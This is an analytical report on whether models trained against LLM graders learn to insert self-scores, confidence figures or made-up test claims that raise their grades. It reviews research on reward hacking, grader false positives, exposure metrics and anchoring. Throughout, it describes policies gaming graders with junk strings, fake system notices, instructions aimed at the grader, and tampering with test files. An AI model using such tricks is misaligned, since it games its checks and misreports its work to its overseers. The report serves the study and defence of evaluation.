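# Can AI models sway LLM graders by putting numbers in their answers?

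## LLM graders and the numbers a model can write into its answer

An LLM grader is a language model that scores another model's output. Developers use graders to compare chatbots, filter text and train new models, mostly on tasks that have no answer key. For example, an ordinary program can't check whether a page of medical advice is complete and clear, and people who can are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) called the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" and found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other.

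An LLM grader reads text written by the model it is grading, and that text can include remarks about the answer itself, such as "9/10" or "all 200 tests passed". If such remarks raise the grade, and training rewards high grades, then training may teach a model to write them. This report uses "planted number" for a figure in an answer that can raise the grade without the work being better. The term doesn't imply intent, since a model may write "95% sure" simply because people write it. Self-praise can come with or without a number. A grader that gives a higher grade to an answer containing "this is an excellent answer" may not do so for "9/10", so evidence about verbal praise doesn't settle whether numbers raise grades.

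### How a grader arrives at a score

Some graders compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one or declare a tie. Others score a single answer. Zheng and colleagues described both set-ups, either of which can include a reference solution, and noted their drawbacks. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models being compared, while single scores can miss small differences and may change with a different grader.

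Single-answer grading often relies on a rubric, a list of criteria for the task. Suppose someone asks how to find the median of a list of numbers, and a model replies, "Sort the list and take the middle value." That works only for lists of odd length, because the median of an even-length list is the average of the two middle values. A rubric might contain an essential criterion (the method works for every list), an important one (the answer reports a check of the method) and an optional one (the answer is brief). *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. A grader decided whether an answer met each criterion, and the score was the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. This answer meets only the optional criterion, so it earns 0.3 out of 2.0, or 0.15.

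They also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which they rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This version gave the strongest results overall. In this version, the grader's output also has the same form as a "9/10" in the answer. With a yes-or-no criterion, the grader gives no rating that such a number could match, though the number could still change the verdict.

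Some graders don't write out a verdict. A reward model, for example, returns a number directly. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares written verdicts with the probabilities the grader assigns to "Yes" and "No", and with a small classifier trained on the grader's internal activations. All of these graders process the full answer, including any numbers planted in it.

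### From grade to reward

Most of the relevant training studies use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model in training, called the policy, writes a group of answers to one prompt. The grader scores each answer, and training then makes the answers above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. A score of 0.6 counts in an answer's favour if the other answers average 0.4 and against it if they average 0.8. Because GRPO relies on this comparison, its runs often draw far more samples per prompt than older methods do, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. Gunjal and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt, and the *DeepSeekMath* team drew 64.

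GRPO can reinforce planted numbers in two ways. When the answers in a group are otherwise about equally good, even a small lift in the grade from a "9/10" can decide which of them training reinforces. And when the reward comes only at the end of an answer, GRPO gives every word the same credit, so a good answer that happens to end in "9/10" also earns credit for the "9/10", even if the grader ignored it.

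Reward hacking means gaining reward through a flaw in how it is measured and not by doing the task better. Common forms, according to *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), include padding answers to make them longer, telling users what they want to hear, and exploiting loopholes in coding tasks. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the grader's score as a sum:

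score = true quality + bias + noise

Reward hacking happens when training raises the average bias while the average true quality stays flat or falls. A planted number that sways the grader would add to the bias term. Nobody observes true quality directly, so researchers need a stand-in for it.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak grader, to supply the reward. At regular checkpoints, a panel of three stronger graders rechecked the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly counted as satisfied. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Over the same period, the training reward rose steeply while the panel's score levelled off. With a stronger training grader, the share stayed between 15% and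 28% and showed no upward trend. The panel can make mistakes too, but the pattern was similar on an outside medical benchmark. Under the weak grader, the policy's score on that benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

Most of the weak grader's errors were mundane, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement. Mahmoud and colleagues did not count planted numbers separately, so their result shows how readily a policy can exploit its grader's errors but not whether numbers help it do so.

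### Three kinds of planted number

Now let the median answer run on a little:

> Sort the list and take the middle value. I tested this on 200 random lists and got the right median every time. I am 95% sure it is correct. Overall: 9/10.

The "9/10" is a score the model gave its own answer. It contains no information about medians, and scoring is the grader's job, so the user would lose nothing if it were deleted.

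A confidence figure such as "95% sure" has a better reason to be in an answer. It helps users know how far to trust the answer, provided that the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the answers it calls 95% sure are right. But calibration can only be measured over many answers, so a grader looking at just one can't tell whether its 95% is justified.

The mention of 200 test lists is a numeric claim, a figure offered as evidence about the work. Such claims are the hard case because, if the tests took place, a careful grader should take them into account. Here the tests almost certainly didn't happen, because a random batch of 200 lists would include many of even length, and the method usually gives the wrong value on those. A grader that works this out can catch the claim. But if the answer had instead claimed "94% accuracy on our internal test set", the grader couldn't check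 the figure by reasoning about the answer. It would need the test logs, or at least to know whether the model could run code.

The rubric makes this worse because one of its criteria was whether the answer reports a check, and the answer now does. A grader that applies the wording literally will credit the claim, raising the reward from 0.15 to 0.5 even though the method is just as wrong as before. If the claim also persuades the grader that the method works for every list, the reward reaches 1.0. A blanket rule against crediting such claims would stop this, but it would also penalise every model that really does test its work.

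### Anchor, evidence or instruction

The usual explanation for why a number might sway a grader is anchoring, a psychological effect in which people's judgments shift towards a number they have just seen, even an uninformative one. In the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to produce a number between 0 and 100. They asked subjects whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not shrink the effect.

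People can also anchor on numbers they come up with themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from an initial value, here the result of the first few multiplications, and adjust it too little.

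The meta-analysis *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pools 2,601 effect sizes and finds a large average effect of 0.825 standard deviations. It also finds weaker effects, or none, when the number comes from a random source, which fits poorly with the famous experiment in which a number from a spun wheel shifted people's estimates. One interpretation is that much of what is called anchoring is ordinary inference. Someone who asks whether a price is above or below $500 seems to be hinting that it is near $500.

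A "9/10" written into an answer could affect an LLM grader's score in three ways. It could act as an anchor, pulling the score towards 9 wherever the number came from. It could act as evidence, if the grader treats it as someone's honest assessment and updates on it. Or it could act as an instruction, if the grader treats it as a direction to give that score and complies. The right tests can distinguish these possibilities. Telling the grader that a random number generator produced the figure should remove its value as evidence but not its effect as an anchor. Wording the figure as a command ("award this answer 9/10") should make a difference only if the grader follows instructions inside the text it is grading. The remedies also differ, since a warning to ignore commands does not stop the grader from treating the number as evidence.

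Experiments so far rarely separate these. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) showed graders a made-up earlier score for the answer they were grading, and most gave lower marks as a result. The scores were picked at random, but the graders were not told this. A grader that took the score for a real earlier verdict was arguably behaving sensibly, and Kapetanovic and colleagues note that earlier scores can improve calibration among human raters when individual ratings are noisy. The earlier scores also appeared to come from another evaluator, whereas a "9/10" inside the answer comes from the model being graded, which has the most to gain, so a sensible reader would discount it.

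An older result has the same ambiguity. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 could solve an elementary maths problem when asked directly, yet misjudged a wrong solution to it. In 20 comparisons on ten maths questions, it accepted incorrect answers 14 times without a reference solution and 3 times with one. The wrong answer clearly had some influence, but the test doesn't show whether it worked as an anchor or GPT-4 just didn't check it.

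### What a "yes" would require

For a model to learn through training to sway its grader with a number, three things must be true: the number raises the grade, the model sometimes writes it before training, and training against the grader makes the model write it more often. Testing each one requires a different kind of study.

Testing whether a number raises the grade requires holding the answer's text fixed. Kapetanovic and colleagues did this with 20 answers, varying only the information around them. Some prompts had no history, some described the answer as a revision, and some added an attempt number and an invented score. They acknowledge that this design doesn't isolate the effect of the score, because the attempt number appeared with it. For numbers planted in the answer itself, the natural comparison is between the same answer with nothing added, with a sentence of praise but no figure,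 and with the figure. The praise-only version is needed because an addition can raise a grade for reasons unrelated to its content. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) describe graders that accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct solution to a maths problem. A version with a low figure would also help. If "3/10" lowers the grade, the grader is responding to the value and not just to the presence of a score.

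GRPO can reinforce a number only if the policy sometimes writes it. A grader may be easily swayed by "9/10", but training can't exploit that weakness if the policy never produces the string. Lyu and colleagues cite a small grader that often failed fixed-text tests but was not exploited in another team's training runs, while a more accurate grader built from it was. They suggest sampling the policy before training and counting how often it writes suspect strings, a rate they call the policy's propensity. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from their base policy fell into any of the 14 suspect families they studied. That rate may not hold for confidence figures, which could be far more common, particularly if the prompt asks for them.

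Only a training run can show whether training makes models write these numbers more often, and it needs a count at regular steps and a control run for comparison. Wang and colleagues built a flaw into their own grading set-up. One grader scored the answer normally, and another added a fixed bonus whenever it detected a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They logged the two scores separately, so they could see when the policy began to exploit the bonus. Because they added the bonus themselves, their set-up can show that a policy finds such a reward, but not that an ordinary grader gives one. Lyu and colleagues used the real flaws of existing graders, but they first fine-tuned the policy on examples of the patterns, because no exploitation appeared within 300 steps in control runs without that fine-tuning. The most convincing study would use an existing grader and a policy that hadn't been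 fine-tuned on such examples, and still find the numbers becoming more common during training.

Even that would not be enough for numeric claims. A policy that learned to run more tests would also report more test counts, so someone has to check whether it ran the tests.

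## When training finds a trick that a grader rewards

Training doesn't always exploit a grader's flaws, even serious ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on maths problems, using a small grader to recheck any answer that a program had failed to match with the reference solution. In a separate test on 471 problems, this grader accepted about 24% of "answers" that contained only stray symbols, yet the policy didn't exploit this flaw in training. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the grader to make it more accurate. After about 450 training iterations against the new version, the policy was getting high rewards for single punctuation marks and long runs of gibberish, while GPT-4o's marks for its answers fell.

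Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to exploit the first grader. A more specific explanation is that training finds a trick only when the grader accepts it and the policy writes it often enough.

### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues combine the two in a single number. A pattern's exposure is its propensity (how often the policy writes it before training) times the grader's false-positive rate for it, times the number of answers per training step:

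exposure = answers per step × propensity × false-positive rate

A pattern's exposure is the number of rewarded copies to expect in each step at the start of training. Lyu and colleagues drew 256 answers per step, eight for each of 32 problems. If 1% of answers contain a pattern and the grader accepts it 30% of the time, its exposure is 256 × 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.77. If 4% of answers contain it, the exposure is 3.07. In their main runs, no policy took up a pattern with an exposure below 1.92. At 30% acceptance, a pattern has that exposure when it appears in 2.5% of answers.

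### What one rewarded answer is worth

Exposure counts rewards, but GRPO doesn't give every reward the same weight. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The size of this result, called the "advantage", sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages the answer.

Suppose a grader only accepts or rejects, and it accepts a share q of the eight answers in a group. An accepted answer earns 1 and the average is q, so it sits 1 − q above the average. The standard deviation of the eight marks, with the usual correction for a small sample, is √(8q(1 − q)/7). Dividing the first by the second gives

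advantage of an accepted answer = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

This is 1.87 at q = 0.20, which is typical of the hard problems in Lyu and colleagues' runs, and 0.70 at q = 0.64, which is typical of the easy ones. An accepted trick therefore moved the policy more than two and a half times as hard on a hard problem as on an easy one. The value ranges from 2.47 for the only accepted answer to 0.35 for each of seven accepted answers.

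If all eight answers get the same mark, the standard deviation is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such groups silent. They calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be silent on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with known solve rates. A group that would otherwise be silent can produce an update if the grader accepts a trick. When seven honest attempts fail and the eighth answer fools the grader, training reinforces only the trick. Bay and Yearick also prove that the total update is largest when the marks split evenly. A lone trick therefore produces a smaller total update, but it gets all of the upward push in its group, while each of four accepted answers would get a quarter of the push in theirs. By their formula, which leaves out the small-sample correction, the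 push is 0.33 for the lone trick and 0.125 for each of the four.

The same arithmetic applies to graders that give scores. Suppose four answers score 3 and four score 4. The average is 3.5, and each weaker answer has an advantage of −0.94. If a planted number at the end of one weaker answer leads the grader to raise its score from 3 to 4, the average rises to 3.625 and that answer's advantage becomes +0.72. Training will then make the answer, including the planted number, more likely instead of less likely. The advantage of the four answers that scored 4 without a planted number falls from +0.94 to +0.72.

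A lift of a tenth of a point can earn as large an advantage as a lift of a whole point. If seven answers score 3 and the eighth scores 3.1, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.47, the same as it would get for a 4, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap. A grader that averages many criteria could easily produce differences that small. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, object to this division because it gives extra weight to questions on which the rewards barely vary, and they propose a version of GRPO without it. In that version, the 3.1 would earn an advantage of only 0.09 and the 4 would earn 0.88, so small lifts would have much less effect on training. The change would do less to reduce the difference between hard and easy problems. Lyu and colleagues calculate that an accepted answer in their runs would still get an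 advantage of about 0.8 on hard problems and 0.33 to 0.39 on easy ones.

### Which pattern comes first

Lyu and colleagues tested whether exposure, measured before training, predicts which of a grader's flaws a policy will exploit. They used 14 families of patterns, 13 of them from Huang and colleagues. The families include stray punctuation, random characters, bare assertions that the answer is right, fake system notices and instructions addressed to the grader. In every family, the pattern replaces the answer, and a response with real working or a boxed final answer doesn't count.

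Lyu and colleagues tested seven graders, ranging from 0.5 to 35 billion parameters, that each compared the policy's answer with a reference solution. They measured false-positive rates by submitting one fixed text per family of patterns as the answer to 471 problems. They then raised the policy's propensity to produce the patterns by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the patterns. Each family made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and these shares rotated across three versions of the policy so that every family had each share once. The rotation makes the study an experiment and not just a correlation, because it changed a pattern's propensity between versions while the grader's false-positive rate for that pattern stayed the same.

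Lyu and colleagues did 36 main runs of 300 steps each. In 24 of them, they used four graders to train all three versions of the policy, once on hard problems and once on easy ones. In another nine, they used the other three graders to train each version on hard problems only. The last three were control runs without any added patterns. They counted a pattern as exploited once the rate of wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row.

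That happened in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern exploited had the highest exposure, which is the product of false-positive rate and propensity. It had the highest false-positive rate in 6 runs and the highest propensity in 2, and in 5 runs it had neither.

False-positive rates still predict well which patterns a policy will exploit. In the 24 runs with the first four graders, exposure ranked a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen pattern that no policy exploited 97% of the time, and the false-positive rate alone did so 94% of the time. A developer who only audits the grader will get a decent list of its dangerous flaws but will often be wrong about which comes first. Ranking patterns by the grader's accuracy on ordinary answers was right only 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

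In the main runs, the patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more contamination than a developer would expect in practice. Six further runs added only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. Lyu and colleagues chose pairs in which one pattern was more common and the other was accepted more often, and they recorded their predictions before training. The table shows three of these runs; the other three repeated the same pairings.

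| Grader | Pattern | Propensity | Accepted | Exposure | Exploited from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.33 | step 60 |
| | Claim that a proof exists | 0.6% | 90% | 1.35 | never |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Lone punctuation mark | 2.5% | 69% | 4.33 | step 40 |
| | Opening phrase with no reasoning | 0.7% | 86% | 1.46 | step 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that a proof exists | 1.4% | 90% | 3.23 | step 60 |
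| | Fake system notice | 1.9% | 30% | 1.43 | never |

The pattern with the higher exposure came first in all six. The grader accepted that pattern less often than the other in the first two pairings, and the policy wrote it less often in the third.

Exposure predicts little about what happens after that. In three of the six runs, including the second in the table, the other pattern later displaced the first, despite having a starting exposure below 1.92. Once most answers in a group use a trick, the group's average acceptance rate approaches the trick's own, so only a pattern that the grader accepts more often can still spread. A trick with modest exposure can therefore become the most common one if the grader accepts it often enough and the policy keeps writing it.

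### Why only hard problems

In the main runs, the policy exploited patterns only on hard problems, which it had solved once or twice in eight tries before training. In 7 of the 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, it exploited a pattern on the hard problems and none on the easy ones. On easy problems, it didn't exploit even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4.

One reason is the larger advantage on hard problems. Another is that a trick becomes more common in training only if the grader accepts it more often than the policy's average answer. A pattern accepted 60% of the time does much better than ordinary answers that succeed 20% of the time, but slightly worse than ordinary answers that succeed 64% of the time, though its exposure is the same in both cases. Lyu and colleagues tried a score that subtracts the average acceptance rate from the pattern's own, and it separated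 exploited from unexploited patterns better than exposure did (99% against 97%).

This protection probably doesn't extend to planted numbers. The patterns in this study replace the answer, so a policy that uses one gives up its chance of being right. Adding "9/10" to a real answer has almost no downside, so training can favor it even if it raises the grade only slightly above what the same answer would get without it.

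A closer analogue is *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a set of small experiments by the AI company Prime Intellect. Its researchers asked a 1-billion-parameter model to write short texts that met a list of formal requirements, and secretly added a bonus whenever a text contained the word "silver". No language model did the grading. When the requirements were so strict that the model almost never met them all, the word appeared in half of the texts after 38 training steps. This took 47 to 51 steps when the requirements were so lax that the model always met them, and 58 to 77 when the model could make steady progress. So here the easy version encouraged the trick too. If all the texts in a group do equally well on the task, only the bonus makes their rewards differ.

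Planted numbers could behave the same way on easy tasks, as long as the grading scale still allows a higher score. If a grader only accepts or rejects answers and already accepts them all, adding a number could not raise the score. None of these studies trained a policy under both conditions to check.

### Blocking a pattern, or using a newer grader

Lyu and colleagues also repeated four of the hard-problem runs with a filter that rejected one pattern. In two runs, they blocked the pattern that the grader accepted most often. The policy had originally exploited a different pattern, and it did so again. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited. The policy exploited another one instead, only 10 steps later than in the original run in one case and 20 in the other. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit in three of the four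 runs, while the false-positive rate did so in none. In the fourth run, the pattern with the highest exposure was a fake system notice. The grader accepted answers with the notice 30% of the time, but it already accepted 26% of ordinary answers, so the notice offered almost no gain.

The short delays are a bad sign for any defence that blocks a single pattern, which might include removing numbers before grading. But these policies had already learned 14 tricks in fine-tuning, and a policy that had learned only one might take longer to find a substitute.

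Newer graders reject most of these patterns. Qwen3.6-35B, released in 2026, accepted a lone punctuation mark on 85% of the problems but accepted no other pattern on more than about 3%. Qwen3.8-27B accepted no pattern on more than 1.5%. Lyu and colleagues calculated that exposure to it would stay below 0.17, so they did not train against it. Both models rejected almost every text that simply announced a favourable verdict.

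A small grader can also be hard to exploit. xVerify-0.5B, which outputs a verdict without writing out any reasoning, accepted no pattern on more than 0.4% of the problems, and no policy exploited it. Huang and colleagues trained a policy against a larger xVerify model and found that the grader's rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. They think a grader that writes out its reasoning first is easier to steer, because the text under review can influence the reasoning. However, all of these graders had a reference solution to compare with, which graders of open-ended work usually lack.

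### How rare is too rare

Before any fine-tuning, Lyu and colleagues' policy wrote 19 suspect answers in 174,760. Even if a grader had accepted all of them, the exposure would be below 0.03, about 70 times lower than 1.92. But 1.92 is not a safety limit, because a lower exposure may only delay exploitation. Exploitation tended to set in after the pattern had collected a few hundred rewards, at a step inversely proportional to exposure. On their fitted curve, it would set in around step 90 for the worked example with an exposure of 3.07, and around step 370 for the one with 0.77, after their runs had ended. An exposure of 0.03 would need more than 10,000 steps, but that estimate extrapolates far beyond the data.

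Prime Intellect's results also suggest that models can learn rare tricks, but more slowly than common ones. In another set of runs, the researchers rewarded a single word in stories about an ancient forest and varied how common that word was before training. A word that initially appeared in 7.8% of stories reached half of them in 11 steps. One that started at 0.31% took 45 steps. "Tuesday", which started at 0.16%, had reached 48% by step 100 and was still climbing. These runs always rewarded the chosen word, so they isolate the effect of its starting frequency. Learning would be slower still if the grader rewarded a trick only some of the time.

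Huang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter policy found the punctuation and gibberish tricks without being fine-tuned on examples of them. Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against the same grader, also without the added examples, and it wrote only five suspect answers in 76,800 and never exploited the grader. The policies, training data and run lengths all differed, so it isn't clear which of them explains the different results, but one model's low propensity to exploit a grader is poor evidence about another model's.

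Fine-tuning data can also raise a propensity by accident. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle along with the test code that checked the solution, so a model could either solve the puzzle or tamper with the files. Only two of eight models learned to cheat when they went straight into reinforcement learning. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating. After that, Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles, while Llama 3.1-8B stayed near zero. In a separate test on three smaller models, with the amount of data held fixed, a higher share of cheating examples led to earlier cheating. This supports the dose effect in Lyu and colleagues' data, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The cheating in *Countdown-Code* fooled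 a program, not an LLM grader, but propensity should play the same role. Wang and colleagues also cite rarity as the reason their policies never exploited two built-in bonuses, though the policies did eventually learn to exploit a bonus for self-praise.

Propensity alone doesn't determine the timing, however. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 coding runs and found that a model that cheated more before training could still take longer to reach the point where it cheated in half of its answers. Models reached that point sooner when more answers were drawn per problem, or when easy problems came before hard ones. Results also varied between runs with identical set-ups. These findings don't contradict those of Lyu and colleagues, who mostly compared patterns competing within one run, under the same training settings. But they do mean that Lyu and colleagues' fitted curve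 and the figure of 1.92 shouldn't be carried over to other training set-ups.

Rare propensities are hard to measure. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 answers per policy and difficulty level, which was enough for runs of 300 steps, since a pattern missing from all 4,000 probably had an exposure below 0.2. Rarer patterns can emerge in longer runs, and plain sampling needs many more answers to detect them. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried a shortcut on coding exploits. It gave the model's reasoning an opening that favoured cheating, then corrected statistically for how unlikely that opening was. The first estimate was too low by a factor of about 100,000. The trend in the estimates did predict which exploits would emerge, but the test was easy and used fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning.

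### From verdict words to scores

Lyu and colleagues' study is the best evidence so far on which grader flaws a policy will find, but it doesn't cover numbers used as scores. The patterns they studied were verdict words, false claims and junk text. They used a single policy of 1.5 billion parameters, which had learned the patterns from deliberately contaminated data, and every problem had a whole-number answer that a grader could compare with a reference.

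Both parts of exposure could be quite different for planted numbers. Where a prompt asks for a confidence figure, nearly every answer will contain one, so the thing to measure is how often the figure is high. A few hundred samples would be enough. The false-positive rate is harder to apply here, because a "9/10" at the end of a decent answer mostly raises the grade slightly rather than turning a rejection into an acceptance. The natural substitute is the average increase in the grade.

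Training may also teach a model to exploit a grader's ordinary mistakes rather than to add numbers. Haosen Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on school maths problems against graders that had no reference solution. The policies learned to write fluent but wrong solutions, such as one with every step correct except the final sum. Under a 1-billion-parameter grader, one policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while the share of its answers that the grader accepted rose from 62% to 100%. In a typical pairing, the grader accepted about 13 wrong answers out of 64 at every step from the start, so these mistakes were rewarded more often than any rare trick could be.

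In Lyu and colleagues' runs, the reference solution mostly ruled out this kind of error, so odd strings were the main way to fool the grader. Rubric grading of open-ended work is closer to Wang's set-up. A model trained with rubric grading may learn to sound right long before it learns to write "9/10", so a rise in reward without a rise in quality wouldn't show that numbers in the answers were the cause.

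## Tests that show a grader an earlier score

In the largest test of whether a number changes the grade of a fixed text, Kapetanovic and colleagues put the number next to the answer instead of inside it. Some systems send a weak answer back for revision and then grade the new version, sometimes with the old score still in the prompt. The researchers wanted to know whether the first score influences the second.

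GPT-5.2 wrote the 20 answers, five each for summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. It was told to be "competent but not exceptional". Eight other models graded the answers from 0 to 5, with 4.0 as the pass mark. The grading prompt had three versions. The first had no metadata, the second had only the revision notice, and the third added an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a random prior score between 0 and 3.99. Each grader scored every answer 100 times with each version at each of four temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's output is). Of the resulting 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a usable score.

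Kapetanovic and colleagues used only prior scores below the pass mark, because an answer that passes does not go back for revision. This suits their question but makes the test a poor fit for studying planted numbers, since no model has a reason to write "2/5" under its own answer.

### Lower grades for the same text

The table compares the third version of the prompt with the first.

| Grader | Change in score (0 to 5) | Change in acceptance (percentage points) |
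|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

For every grader except Llama-3.1-8B, the 95% interval for the change in score lies below zero. The intervals come from resampling the 20 tasks, so they show how much the result depends on the choice of texts. Claude's interval is very wide, from −1.14 to −0.25. The two increases in acceptance could be due to chance.

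A small shift in score can change many decisions if a grader's scores cluster around the pass mark. Gemma-2-9B lowered its scores by only 0.07 on average, yet its acceptance rate fell by almost 6 points. A bigger or better grader is not an obvious fix. Two commercial models had the largest drops, and among the three Llama models, the 3-billion-parameter one shifted a lot, while the 8-billion and 70-billion ones barely did.

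The earlier score had little effect on code review, where the average change was −0.047, compared with −0.28 to −0.34 for the other kinds of task. Perhaps code gives a grader more to check, so the grader relies less on the earlier score. But there were only five code tasks, and the pattern varied between graders.

Most of the answers were decent, which may have left their grades more room to fall than to rise, but this doesn't seem to fully explain the drop. Kapetanovic and colleagues looked at the 60 pairs of grader and task where the average grade without metadata was between 3.0 and 4.5. The grade fell in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.23.

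### Does the size of the prior score matter?

If the prior score works as an anchor, a 1.0 should lower the grade more than a 3.9. To test this, Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade one creative-writing answer 100 times with each prior score of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. The average grade was 5.00 with no metadata, 4.80 with only the revision notice and 4.36 with the prior score.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also recorded the probabilities GPT-4.1 assigned to each possible first digit of its score. Without metadata, "5" had a probability of 0.926 and "4" had 0.074. With a prior score in the prompt, the probability of "4" rose to essentially 1. Changing the prior score from 1.0 to 3.9 barely affected these probabilities. They call this pattern threshold-like, meaning that the grade drops when the metadata is present but depends little on the size of the number.

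This pattern fits better with the grader treating the prior score as evidence than with anchoring, since any score below 4.0 means that the answer has already failed once. But the pattern comes from a single answer, chosen because the effect on it was strong. The measurement also covers only the first digit, so it would miss a fall from 4.5 to 4.2. Of the three Llama models tested next, the smallest partly repeated the pattern and the other two hardly reacted to the metadata.

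In another of their GPT-4.1 tests, on a summarisation task, the same four prior scores lowered the average grade from 4.245 to 3.817, but this time the grade also depended on the value of the prior score. Each extra point on the prior score raised the grade by 0.267. The grade was therefore almost 0.8 points higher with a prior score of 3.9 than with one of 1.0, a bigger difference than the average drop.

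Kapetanovic and colleagues reasonably treat this slope as a secondary detail, because they care about the total effect. For planted numbers, the slope is more interesting, because a planted score would be high. If the line continued past 3.9, a prior score above about 4.1 would start to raise the grade, and a 5 would add roughly a quarter of a point. This is an extrapolation from one text and one grader, and the line may not stay straight above the pass mark. Still, high numbers could push grades up even though nearly every grade in the study went down.

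### A warning and step-by-step reasoning

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two changes to the prompt on the same summarisation task. In one, they told GPT-4.1 to go through the rubric criterion by criterion, with evidence, before scoring. In the other, they told it to disregard "any prior scores, attempt numbers, or revision metadata".

| Prompt | Grade without metadata | Grade with prior score | Change | Extra grade per point of prior score |
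|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | 0.267 |
| Step by step | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | 0.506 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | −0.007 |

Neither change reduced the drop. Step-by-step reasoning made it about 50% larger and nearly doubled the effect of the number's value. It also used 18% more tokens (the chunks of text that models process and providers charge for).

The warning eliminated the influence of the earlier score's value, but any answer with this metadata still received a flat penalty. Kapetanovic and colleagues count this as a failure, and for a revision system it is. The result may be more encouraging for resisting a planted "9/10", because the revision notice or the attempt number could account for some or all of the penalty, and a self-assigned score comes with neither. But the warning referred to metadata outside the answer, so a grader might obey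 it and still take the answer's own claims at face value.

### When the earlier verdict is a label

A second experiment used real data from a company's system for checking message campaigns. People had labelled 441 messages as compliant, drifting or prohibited, so this time each message had a right answer. An older classifier, based on Llama-3-8B, had labelled 49.66% of them correctly.

GPT-4.1 first re-examined the 222 messages that the classifier had got wrong. It corrected 21.62% of them with no metadata and 22.97% with only a revision notice, so the notice by itself did no harm in this test. When the prompt contained both the revision notice and the classifier's wrong label, GPT-4.1 corrected 11.26%.

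Kapetanovic and colleagues took the 219 messages that the classifier had labeled correctly, assigned each a wrong label at random, and showed GPT-4.1 each message with and without that label. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.26% without the label to 68.49% with it. Of the 167 messages it judged correctly without the label, it switched 17 (10.18%) to the wrong label it was shown.

The labels in this experiment were words, so the results don't show how a number would affect the grader. They also leave open whether GPT-4.1 was wrong to give the labels weight. Without a label, it got about 49% of the messages right across the two groups, no better than the old classifier, and it is sensible to give some weight to a second opinion of equal quality. The experiment showed GPT-4.1 only wrong labels, so it could detect the harm from relying on them but not the benefit.

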